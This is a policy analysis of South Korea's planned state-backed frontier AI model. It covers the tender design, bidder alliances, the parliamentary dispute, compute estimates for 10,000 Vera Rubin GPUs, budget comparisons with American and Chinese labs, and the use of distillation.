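The simplest solution is to close the tender after the contest's result is final and accept a start in about May. The later start would do little harm, because the new chips are unlikely to be in service before the autumn. The ministry could instead name a preferred bidder in February and settle the terms later. It would keep its announced date but lose bargaining power, because the bidder would know that the government could hardly withdraw.

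### Possible bidders and the alliances of August

No company seems to have announced a bid, although Nam reports that the contest's teams told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require a project like this one. Companies' behaviour in the two smaller tenders of August 2026 is better evidence of how they might bid and with whom.

| Company | Position in the contest at the end of August | Tender for the free public service | Tender for the cybersecurity model |
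|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | In the third round | Joined Kakao's group | Joined Naver Cloud's group |
| SK Telecom | In the third round | Led a group | Led a group |
| Upstage | In the third round | Joined KT's group | Joined SK Telecom's group |
| Naver Cloud | Out since January | Did not apply | Led the winning group |
| Motif Technologies | Out since August | Joined KT's group | Not among the reported members |
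| Kakao | Not selected in 2025 | Led a group | Not among the reported members |
| KT | Not selected in 2025 | Led a group | Not among the reported members |

The groups for the public service come from 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*.

The alliances for the cybersecurity tender formed at the last moment. The IT services company LG CNS had planned to lead a group of LG companies, using LG AI Research's model EXAONE. Instead, it applied jointly with Naver Cloud on 26 August, the day applications closed. The industry had expected three bidders, but SK Telecom recruited Upstage just before the deadline, leaving two. *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (최, 2026) describes these moves. Observers thought Upstage's move had helped push LG and Naver together, according to *네이버·LG vs SKT·업스테이지…보안 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026).

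Companies competing in one programme will work together in another, and they can agree to do so within days. SK Telecom and Upstage were competing in the contest at the time and still are.

The rules of each tender explain much of this. The public service has to include other companies' Korean models, so every group needed a partner with a model. The cybersecurity tender had only one winner, so joining a strong competitor was more attractive than risking a loss to it. The frontier tender may also have a single winner, with a far larger prize, so the pressure to join forces should be stronger.

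But the August alliances required little of their members. Each of the two cybersecurity groups had two foundation models and could use each where it worked best. A frontier project has to train one model, so the partners would need to agree on one design and one technical leader, and some might have to stop developing their own largest models. The companies did not have to make that decision when only 256 GPUs were at stake, and the alliances may not survive it.

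Naver Cloud has given the clearest sign that it would commit its own resources. It stayed out of the public service to concentrate on the cybersecurity bid and planned, if it won, to add more of its own GPUs than the state would supply. It also operates what 박 describes as the country's largest AI cluster. However, the ministry was due to sign the cybersecurity contract in September, and the ten months of support would run until about July 2027, so Naver Cloud and its LG partners would still be building the cybersecurity model when work on the frontier model is supposed to start.

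SK Telecom has competed in all three programmes. It can offer a model, data centres and a large consumer service, but from 15 December it must also run its part of the free public service while finishing the contest. Upstage and Motif have strong technology and have so far joined other companies' bids in these tenders. They look more likely to be partners than leaders, unless the ministry lets them raise money after the selection.

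#### If everyone joins the same bid

If the two groups from the cybersecurity tender merged, the ministry might receive only one serious bid. Some officials might welcome a bid that brought most of the country's experienced teams together. But the ministry would have nothing to compare it with and would be in a weak position to negotiate the price of the shares or the state's veto rights.

It could avoid this by choosing the lead developer first and letting other companies join afterwards on terms set out in the notice. Companies would then compete on their plans and could still pool their people later. The losers would need a good reason to join, such as a guaranteed right to use the finished model.

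### The dispute in parliament

The ministry gave its main explanation for holding an open tender at the audit on 6 October, when Park Jeong-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, asked whether Minister Bae and a few colleagues had simply settled the matter inside the ministry.

Bae, who said he had proposed the project himself, replied that officials had not yet written up some of the minutes. When Park pressed for the meeting papers, Bae said he would first have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*).

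On 23 October, Park warned of preferential treatment for one group and pressure on businesses. Park also complained that the ministry had not handed over even an internal approval document for a project of this size.

According to 서, Bae gave these answers:

- The president had not ordered the project, and Bae had not heard the president's reaction to it directly.
- Some of the preparatory meetings had minutes and others did not. The ministry had submitted everything that was officially recorded.
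- The finance authorities objected to releasing the draft budget of 29 May because nobody had ever given parliament such a draft.
- The ministry had dropped its first plan, which gave the work to the contest's two finalists, to avoid concentrating support on particular companies.

Bae added that a failure could seriously affect the national economy.

#### Who made the decision

These answers make clear who proposed the project, but not who approved its design. The cabinet and parliament approved the money in the normal way, but Park wanted the reasoning behind a single large project, and that reasoning is still not public. Bae's account of the minutes also changed. Bae said on 6 October that some minutes were unfinished, which suggests that they would follow, but said on 23 October that some meetings had none.

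Bae's claim to have submitted all official records is hard to reconcile with the draft budget, which the ministry let Park's office inspect but would not hand over. Bae may have meant only records of meetings. If so, and if Park is right about the missing approval document, the ministry may have developed the plan for months without formally recording a decision. This would be poor practice for a project of this size, but not evidence of favouritism.

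Other reporting supports Bae's account of how the plan changed. On 1 September the contest still seemed likely to feed into the frontier project after the third evaluation, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That fits a plan built around the two finalists, and the ministry probably dropped that plan during September. Only internal papers could confirm that fear of favouritism was the reason.

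#### How far an open tender answers the charge

An open tender is better than the first plan, even though one winner may still receive all the chips. But it leaves the ministry free to favour a company through its choice of criteria, weightings and judges.

이 reports that Ryu is considering an advantage for the two finalists. A large enough advantage would revive, under another name, the plan that Bae says the ministry abandoned to avoid favouritism. Dropping the advantage would do more to answer Park than anything Bae said at the hearings.

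The choice of judges needs similar care. Most of the judges who picked Motif for the contest in early 2026 had also worked on the contest's other evaluations. If the same people judge the tender, they will be assessing companies they have already advanced or eliminated. The ministry has tended to withhold losing teams' scores to protect their reputations. That is harder to justify when the state is investing trillions of won, and the ministry can reasonably ask companies bidding for such a sum to accept publication of their scores.

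Bae's career is another reason for caution. Until he became minister in 2025, he headed LG AI Research, one of the three teams left in the contest. Park did not raise this in the exchanges that 서 reports, and there is no public evidence that Bae has helped his former employer. Still, he proposed the project, and his ministry will choose the winner. If a group that includes LG wins, many people will suspect the result even if the evaluation was fair. Bae could reduce that suspicion by withdrawing from the selection before the notice appears and leaving the final decision to a panel with no ties to the bidders.

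## How large a model 10,000 chips can train

If the lead developer used all 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for 100 days, it could put roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations into a single model (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That is about 90 to 330 times the training compute of A.X K2, SK Telecom's entry in the national foundation model contest. It is probably also more than any Chinese open-weight model had needed by the summer of 2026. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

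C = N × P × u × t

C is the training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are mostly multiplications and additions. N is the number of chips, P is the maximum number of operations one chip can perform per second, u is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. The plan sets N at 10,000, and a 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, but P and u are less certain.

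### The speed of one chip

A chip works faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, but it also rounds more coarsely, which can spoil the training. Nvidia lists a Vera Rubin's peak training speed as 4 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit. These are dense rates, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion for running finished models, but this sparse rate assumes that the chip can skip some numbers because they are zero, which ordinary training can't rely on.

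The 8-bit rate is the most sensible basis for an estimate because SK Telecom has already trained A.X K2 with 8-bit numbers. Training with 4-bit numbers would in theory double the result. In SK Telecom's tests, running the finished model with 4-bit numbers lowered accuracy by less than one point, but training is more sensitive to rounding.

The estimates also depend on what the ministry counts as one GPU. A Vera Rubin GPU is a package containing two dies, or pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If "10,000" meant dies, every estimate would halve. The ministry seems to count packages, because 최 gave the speed of each Vera Rubin in its 2026 purchase as 35 quadrillion operations a second, which is Nvidia's 4-bit training rate for a whole package.

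The specifications also cast doubt on the "up to six times" speed-up over Blackwell chips that the Korean press reported in July. Tom's Hardware puts peak training speed at 3.5 times Blackwell's, and Nvidia projects that a large training job will need a quarter as many GPUs, so a factor of about four is a safer estimate.

### How much of the peak a run achieves

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. According to a rule of thumb in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open model, each gigabyte per second of connection speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second for that model's design. By this rule, a Vera Rubin at full 8-bit speed needs about 2.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia lists 3 terabytes per second within a rack, which leaves little if any margin, and only 0.45 between racks. The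 developer will have to arrange the model so that most traffic stays within a rack.

Finished runs show what share of the peak is realistic, because there is a second way to calculate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, and tracing the error back to work out how to adjust the weights takes about four. *NITP* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this factor of six as common practice.

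"Active" matters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Most of A.X K2's layers use eight of 256 experts for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. As a result, only 33 billion of the model's 688 billion parameters, about 5 per cent, are active for any one token. The rest can store knowledge without adding much computation, though they still take up memory. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, also counts only active parameters when it estimates the compute of such models.

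SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens before the final tuning, so the main training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives the hardware as 512 B200 chips for approximately 70 days. A B200 has an 8-bit peak of 4.5 to 5 quadrillion operations a second, so the run achieved 10 to 12 per cent of the peak. The chips were busier than this, but the percentage excludes work that added nothing to the training, such as calculating many intermediate results a second time to save memory.

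*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that Chinese companies reach 15 to 35 per cent of peak performance at this stage. Those figures are mostly relative to the slower 16-bit peak, so 35 per cent of the 8-bit peak would be a very good result. A Korean team using a new chip, and twenty times as many GPUs as SK Telecom had, could easily start near 10 per cent.

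| Number format | Peak per GPU (operations a second) | 100-day run at 10% of peak | 100-day run at 35% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 quadrillion | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 17.5 quadrillion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 4-bit | 35 quadrillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 10.6 × 10²⁶ |

Both 8-bit results exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that Korean rules use for extra safety duties.

### Text may run out before the chips do

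At 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak, the cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The table applies that rate to four models.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Time on 10,000 Vera Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 as SK Telecom trained it | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 hours |
| A.X K2 on all the text its team had collected | 33 billion | 16.2 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 day |
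| A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days |
| Nvidia's example of a very large model | 480 billion (assumed) | 100 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 95 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because a model can usefully learn from only so many tokens at once. But the table shows that the cluster could train a model far larger than anything Korea has built. Nvidia's example has 10 trillion total parameters. The company does not say how many are active, so the figure of 480 billion is an estimate based on the active share in A.X K2.

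SK Telecom used only about half of its 16.2 trillion tokens because it lacked the computing power and time to train on the rest. The frontier developer would be short of data instead. Training a model like A.X K2 on all 16.2 trillion tokens would take the new chips about a day, and the trillion tokens the state plans to buy would add about an hour and a half.

The developer could use the remaining capacity to train a larger model, but that model would cost more to run for every user. SK Telecom deliberately prioritized fast, cheap operation over the best use of its training compute. The developer could also have existing models write more training text, or spend more on the stages after the main run. I expect a mixture of all three, with far fewer active parameters than the chips would allow.

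### American and Chinese training runs

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. A Korean run would need close to 35 per cent of the peak to match that American model, which will be more than two years old by the time all the new chips are in service.

Later American models may have used much more compute, but their developers have mostly not said how much. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a frontier model would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2026 and 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year later.

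The second figure may be too high. The largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days if it devoted every chip to one run and achieved 35 per cent of its peak speed. An American training run in 2027 could plausibly use several times 10²⁷ operations, about ten times the best Korean result.

Chinese models are the more relevant comparison, because Vice Minister Ryu wants a model just behind the top Chinese open ones, and by that standard the chips look much more adequate. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, the main run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at 10 per cent of their peak speed, the 10,000 chips would perform about 14 times as many operations in 100 days.

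Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to Tom's Hardware. If it had the same share of active parameters as V4-Pro and was trained on the same amount of text, it would have needed about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Doubling both the active parameters and the text raises this to about 7 × 10²⁵, half of the low Korean estimate. These figures exclude training after the main run, which could add a good deal.

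But the Chinese companies will train larger models before the Korean chips arrive. If their training runs also grow fivefold a year, a successor to Kimi K3 at the start of 2028 would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within the Korean range. It is unclear whether they can keep up that pace under American chip controls.

Equal compute would not guarantee an equal model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's while using 8 or 16 billion active parameters, depending on the mode, instead of 49 billion. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the newer one needed a third of the compute or less. DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data.

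A Korean developer could copy some of these gains, though the experience of running very large jobs is harder to copy. Epoch AI says a company with little compute can catch up by improving its own methods faster, adopting the leaders' discoveries, or using the leaders' models, for instance to write training text. SK Telecom already does the last with stronger open models.

### Everything else that needs the chips

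A developer has to find out what works before starting the main run. SK Telecom, for example, first used a small model with 3 billion active parameters to test a technique for keeping training stable. Many such trials fail, and some large runs end in models that the developer never releases.

Reinforcement learning follows the main run. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Most of this stage goes to generating attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Even specialists are unsure how inefficiently, since Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent of the peak in one part of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in another. The chips also have to generate any synthetic training data.

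Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of research spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The figures for the two Chinese companies are based on their share-listing documents, and all three estimates have wide margins of error. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, whose compute is especially uncertain, lowers its share to 12.2 per cent. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, but the evidence is mixed, since Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

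A 100-day run on the whole cluster would use 27 per cent of a year's chip time. That is more than any of the three companies managed, though only slightly more than MiniMax.

Serving users would also take up part of the cluster. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A new Korean model would start with far fewer customers. Gong Jin-ho, a science ministry official, estimated in September that about 2,000 B200 chips could serve ten million daily users of the free public AI service, 서 reported. That equals about 500 Vera Rubins. But Nvidia says that agents can use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. At that rate, the same number of users would need about 7,700 Vera Rubins, more than three quarters of the cluster.

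The table shows the calculation for the 100-day run repeated for different ways of dividing one year's chip time, again assuming 8-bit numbers and 10 to 35 per cent of peak speed.

| Division of the year's chip time | GPUs left for a 100-day main run | Training compute | Active parameters on 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip on the main run for 100 days | 10,000 | 1.5 to 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 700 billion to 2.5 trillion |
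| No users, main run gets MiniMax's share | 8,200 | 1.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 580 billion to 2 trillion |
| No users, main run gets OpenAI's share | 3,500 | 0.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 250 to 860 billion |
| Half for users, MiniMax's share of the rest | 4,100 | 0.6 to 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 290 billion to 1 trillion |
| Half for users, OpenAI's share of the rest | 1,750 | 0.3 to 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 120 to 430 billion |

Even the last case allows more than twice the compute estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the developer could almost certainly carry out a main run on the scale of the Chinese models of mid-2026. Matching the Chinese models of early 2028 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than the last case or the OpenAI case without users allows, and the fourth case could only just reach it with very high utilisation.

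The ministry also plans to reuse or lease 15,000 older GPUs. If all of them were as fast as a B200, they would add the equivalent of nearly 4,000 Vera Rubins, enough for many of the experiments or a modest public service. But some are slower, and the developer may not get all of them.

### The cluster beside the world's largest

Epoch AI compares data centres by their total peak computing speed at 8-bit precision, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s, an older chip. One Vera Rubin equals about 8.8 H100s on this measure, so 10,000 Vera Rubins equal about 88,000 H100s.

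| Site or group of chips | Date | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the Korean cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented for the first round of Korea's contest | 2025 | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | November 2026 | 81,000 | 0.9 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | January 2026 | 130,000 | 1.5 |
| Noetra, Japan (planned) | Not given | 243,000 | 2.8 |
| Colossus 2, United States | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 12 |
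| Google's Goodnight site, United States (planned) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 23 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, United States (planned) | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 40 |
| Meta Hyperion, United States (planned) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 42 |

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for the contest, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the one for Horinger. The Japanese figure is converted from the 27,500 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia lists for that project.

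The new cluster would have about 29 times the capacity that three Korean teams shared in the contest's first round. It would be slightly larger than Horinger, one of China's big AI sites. But it would be about the size of the world's largest AI data centre in late summer 2024, three years before the Korean chips are likely to be in service.

A training run may use only part of a data centre's compute. Colossus 2 has several users, and most large sites also serve customers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones but can devote a larger share of it to training, partly because AI use took off later in China. A Korean developer with few customers would have the same advantage at first.

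Late delivery would quickly shrink the cluster relative to the largest AI site. At the pace of earlier purchases, the chips should enter service between September 2027 and February 2028. In September 2027 the largest site should still be about the size of Colossus 2, and the Korean cluster would have 8 per cent of its capacity. By February, if the American sites open on time, the largest would be Hyperion, and the Korean cluster would have 2.4 per cent of its capacity. Epoch AI gives a margin of about three months for the opening dates of sites that have already set records. It considers the dates for planned sites less certain and more likely to slip than to move earlier. On its smoother long-run trend, in which the record doubles every seven months, a five-month delay would reduce the Korean cluster's relative size by about 40 per cent.

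A delay would also postpone the model. A 100-day run starting on 1 September 2027 would end in the second week of December, while one starting on 1 February 2028 would end in May, and reinforcement learning would still have to follow. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will roughly double in those five months.

The developer could start training before all the chips are installed, though. If half the chips were ready in September and ran until the end of January, they would complete about three quarters of the work of a 100-day run on the full cluster. This would require a design that could start on 5,000 GPUs and later expand to 10,000.

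## Whether the money is enough to compete

The planned budget is far too small to match the leading American companies. It is probably enough to build a model as good as the best Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026, but Chinese developers will have released better ones by the time the Korean model is ready, and matching those would probably take more money. Many Korean organisations would be satisfied with a much less capable model, and the budget is more than enough to build one.

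These answers depend on private investors paying their share. The state's 4.7 trillion won is about $3.5 billion, and equal private matching would bring the total to about $7 billion. The 16 trillion won total cited by the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha would be about $12 billion.

### Spending, commitments and valuations

News reports often set such sums beside figures that measure something else. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 contain several that are easy to confuse:

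| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure expense, third quarter | $9.9 billion | The cost of computing, both for research and for serving customers |
| Capital spending, first half | $482 million | Equipment and buildings that Anthropic bought for itself |
| Seven infrastructure contracts | $630 billion | Future payments to suppliers, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel |
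| Net loss, first half | $80 billion | Mostly a change in the paper value of convertible notes |
| Market value, early December | $1.4 trillion | What investors think the whole company is worth |

None of these figures is the cost of training a model. The computing expense comes from the investor research site Sacra, the market value from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026), and the other three from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

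Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, which includes computing costs, was only $567 million, so most of its $23.3 billion net loss must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the convertible notes again. Even a specialist reporter, Rubio-Licht (2026), mistakenly attributes the net loss largely to computing costs in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

"Cash burn" causes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out spending covered by revenue. Dina reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, so it would spend roughly $80 billion in total. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts a burn of $40 billion on revenue of $105 billion, which would raise its spending to about $145 billion.

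### The American companies

The table compares the frontier project with American and Chinese developers. The figures cover different things, so the comparison is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

| Organisation | What the figure covers | Period | US$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier project, state money | Chips, data and talent | One-off | 3.5 billion |
| Frontier project, equal matching | State and private money | One-off | 7 billion |
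| OpenAI | All expenses | 2025 | 34 billion |
| OpenAI | Research and development only | 2025 | 19 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure | January to September 2026 | 18.8 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Capital spending | 2025 | 91 billion |
| Meta | Capital spending | 2025 | 72 billion |
| Alibaba | Planned cloud and AI infrastructure | Three years from 2025 | At least 53 billion |
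| Moonshot AI | Cash reportedly held | End of 2025 | 1.4 billion |
| MiniMax | All expenses | January to September 2025 | 314 million |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | All expenses | January to June 2025 | 312 million |
| DeepSeek | Rental value of one training run (V3) | 2024 | 5.6 million |

OpenAI's total comes from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), and the research figure comes from *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (财联社, 2026). Alphabet's and Meta's data centres also run search, advertising and other services, so only part of their capital spending is for AI models.

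At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on computing every 33 days as South Korea's entire state contribution to the project. Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million in 2023 and has grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown threefold, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even $12 billion spent over several years would leave the Korean developer far behind.

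The leading developers are unlikely to run out of money soon enough to help South Korea compete. OpenAI's long-term spending plan for computing rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that financing will probably not be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. OpenAI fits that argument less well, because Dina reports that it is still trying to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion and has had to give investors more time.

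Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, less than the total Park cited. This comparison makes the Korean plan look better funded than it is, because customers were paying most of Anthropic's bills by then, and the Korean developer will start with almost no customers.

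### The Chinese laboratories

The sums look much more reasonable against the ministry's actual target, a model just behind the top Chinese open ones. Epoch AI analyzed the accounts that the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax published when they went public in January 2026. Computing for research and development cost Z.ai $183 million in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax $142 million in the first nine months. At those rates, a full year would cost Z.ai $366 million and MiniMax $189 million.

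The Korean chips should cost $2.85 billion to buy, or about $570 million a year if they last five years. That is 1.5 times Z.ai's spending on research computing and three times MiniMax's. Despite Z.ai's lower spending, its GLM-5.2 model was only ten points behind the best American model on the August index.

The state's 25 billion won for talent is about $18.5 million, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in six months. Private investors would have to cover most salaries, as well as any electricity that the chip budget leaves out. Matching Z.ai's staff spending would cost about 195 billion won a year. Electricity might cost as much as another 80 billion won, assuming the chips draw 51 megawatts all year at 180 won per kilowatt-hour.

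Five years of both would cost about 1.4 trillion won. If private investors matched the 4.7 trillion won, their money could cover that cost and leave 3.3 trillion, enough for about 8,600 more GPUs at the budgeted price. Without private money, the developer could have the chips but no secure funding for the people using them.

The comparison's weakness is that Z.ai's figures are from early 2025, more than two years before the new Korean chips are likely to enter service. If Z.ai's spending on research computing tripled every year, like OpenAI's, it would reach $3.3 billion in 2027, nearly six times the yearly cost of the Korean chips. American chip controls may prevent such growth, but the Korean budget may still be modest by Chinese laboratories' standards in 2028, even though it would have been generous in 2025.

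The other Chinese developers are harder to compare. Alibaba plans to spend many times the Korean project's budget on infrastructure, but much of that will serve cloud customers. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and its widely cited $5.6 million training cost estimate should be interpreted with caution.

### What a follower can save

DeepSeek got its figure of about $5.6 million for V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of GPU time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and does not reflect what DeepSeek paid for the chips.

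Denain and Wu estimate that the final run took 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's research computing. If the share was the same for V3, its research computing would have cost roughly $45 million. That is eight times the widely quoted cost of the final run, but it is still far below the American companies' budgets, so the Chinese example is less remarkable but still useful.

By their estimate, final training runs took just under a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. A follower that knew in advance what would work could skip the rest and cut its computing bill to about a tenth of OpenAI's, which is the most a follower could save. Even if OpenAI had spent its entire $19 billion research budget for 2025 on computing, a tenth of that would be $1.9 billion, which is within the Korean state's contribution.

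A follower still has to do some experiments of its own. Published papers describe what worked far more often than what failed, and a design that suits one cluster may need months of adjustment on another. Even Z.ai, which follows the leaders, uses most of its research computing for work other than final training runs. A Korean developer might reasonably hope to avoid half of the work a pioneer does beyond its final runs, which would reduce the bill by 45 per cent.

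Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, wrote in The Korea Times that the national foundation model contest's original goal was becoming harder to reach as foreign models advanced, and that concentrating resources on a frontier model could be more effective. Lee was arguing about how to spend the money and did not estimate how much would be enough.

#### Chip makers and factory data

South Korea has a memory-chip industry, an advantage that most countries trying to catch up in AI lack. But the developer will still have to buy finished GPUs, and there is no sign that Nvidia will charge a Korean buyer less for them.

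Korea's industrial data may be worth more than the funding. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University told Kim that Korea should turn its knowledge of making semiconductors, cars, ships and batteries into an advantage in AI. Ko wants universities and manufacturers to test models on real production lines and work together on assembly and inspection problems. Smaller companies would need standard contracts and secure systems to share data without giving away trade secrets.

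Foreign developers cannot easily buy such data, so this is a strength. But Ko was speaking of models for machines and factories, and records from a battery plant will do little to improve a general model's results in mathematics or cybersecurity. Such records would help Korea build models that its own industries choose, and the ministry already has separate programmes for that.

### Distillation

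Critics of the Chinese example also argue that Chinese laboratories relied partly on their rivals' work through distillation, in which developers train a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or demonstrations of tasks. The developer pays for the teacher's output but not for the research that made it good.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that the use of US AI models to train Chinese ones had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer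 said the method is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can reuse it as often as it likes.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helped the leading Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

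The documents Reuters describes mostly concern smaller models with particular skills. They show that distillation is common but are weak evidence that it produced a model such as Kimi K3. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot copy all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

#### Whether Korea could use it

A Korean developer could technically start distillation immediately. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, large-scale distillation.

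A Korean company would take a greater risk than a Chinese one by secretly distilling an American model. The state would be its shareholder, so a breach of contract could become a diplomatic dispute with an ally. Washington reportedly cut SK Telecom off from Claude Mythos over a disputed suspicion, and secret distillation would give it a much better reason to act. The developer could ask for permission and pay for it, but an American company has little reason to help train a competitor.

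Open models are easier to distil because some licences, such as the one DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, allow it. SK Telecom has already used stronger open models to write training text for A.X K2. Borrowing between countries is also normal in the industry. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

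This route suits the ministry's target because a model can get close to Chinese open models by learning from their answers, though it will struggle to surpass them this way. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stifle original work and come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs. A Korean model trained mainly on Chinese models' answers would run independently, but it would be weaker evidence that Korea could build the next one alone. If Washington is right about the Chinese models, the Korean model would also draw indirectly on American work.

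The frontier tender should specify which models' output the developer may train on. The contest banned the use of other developers' weights, but a ban on training on their models' output would be much harder to enforce and would make it more expensive to match Chinese models. A sensible rule would allow training on the output of licensed open models and require the developer to disclose which ones it used.

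### One year's budget in a continuing race

The plan's biggest financial weakness is that the government has not promised a second payment after the 4.7 trillion won in the 2027 budget. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If Korea bought its 10,000 GPUs a year later, they would therefore make up a much smaller share of the new supply.

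Public money alone could not keep pace for long. If the state's chip budget tripled every year, like OpenAI's spending on computing, it would reach 11.6 trillion won in 2028, about 84 per cent of what the Future Response Fund's growth account can spend in 2027. In 2029 it would reach nearly 35 trillion won, more than 4 per cent of the national budget for 2027.

Following the Chinese laboratories should require slower growth than this, but the developer will need customers or more investment by about 2029. Choi Kyoung-jin's question about how long development will take therefore matters as much for the budget as for the schedule, because a five-year project needs a plan for the four years after 2027.

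Other Korean experts worry that the race will crowd out longer-term work. Park Ji-hwan, head of the company ThinkforBL, said the government should combine quick results with medium- and long-term investment, and should support any areas neglected because the money was divided unevenly. Kim Kee-eung of the National AI Research Hub fears that too little will go to original technology, without which a country will still be following others when the next important method appears.

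#### AI that speeds up its own development

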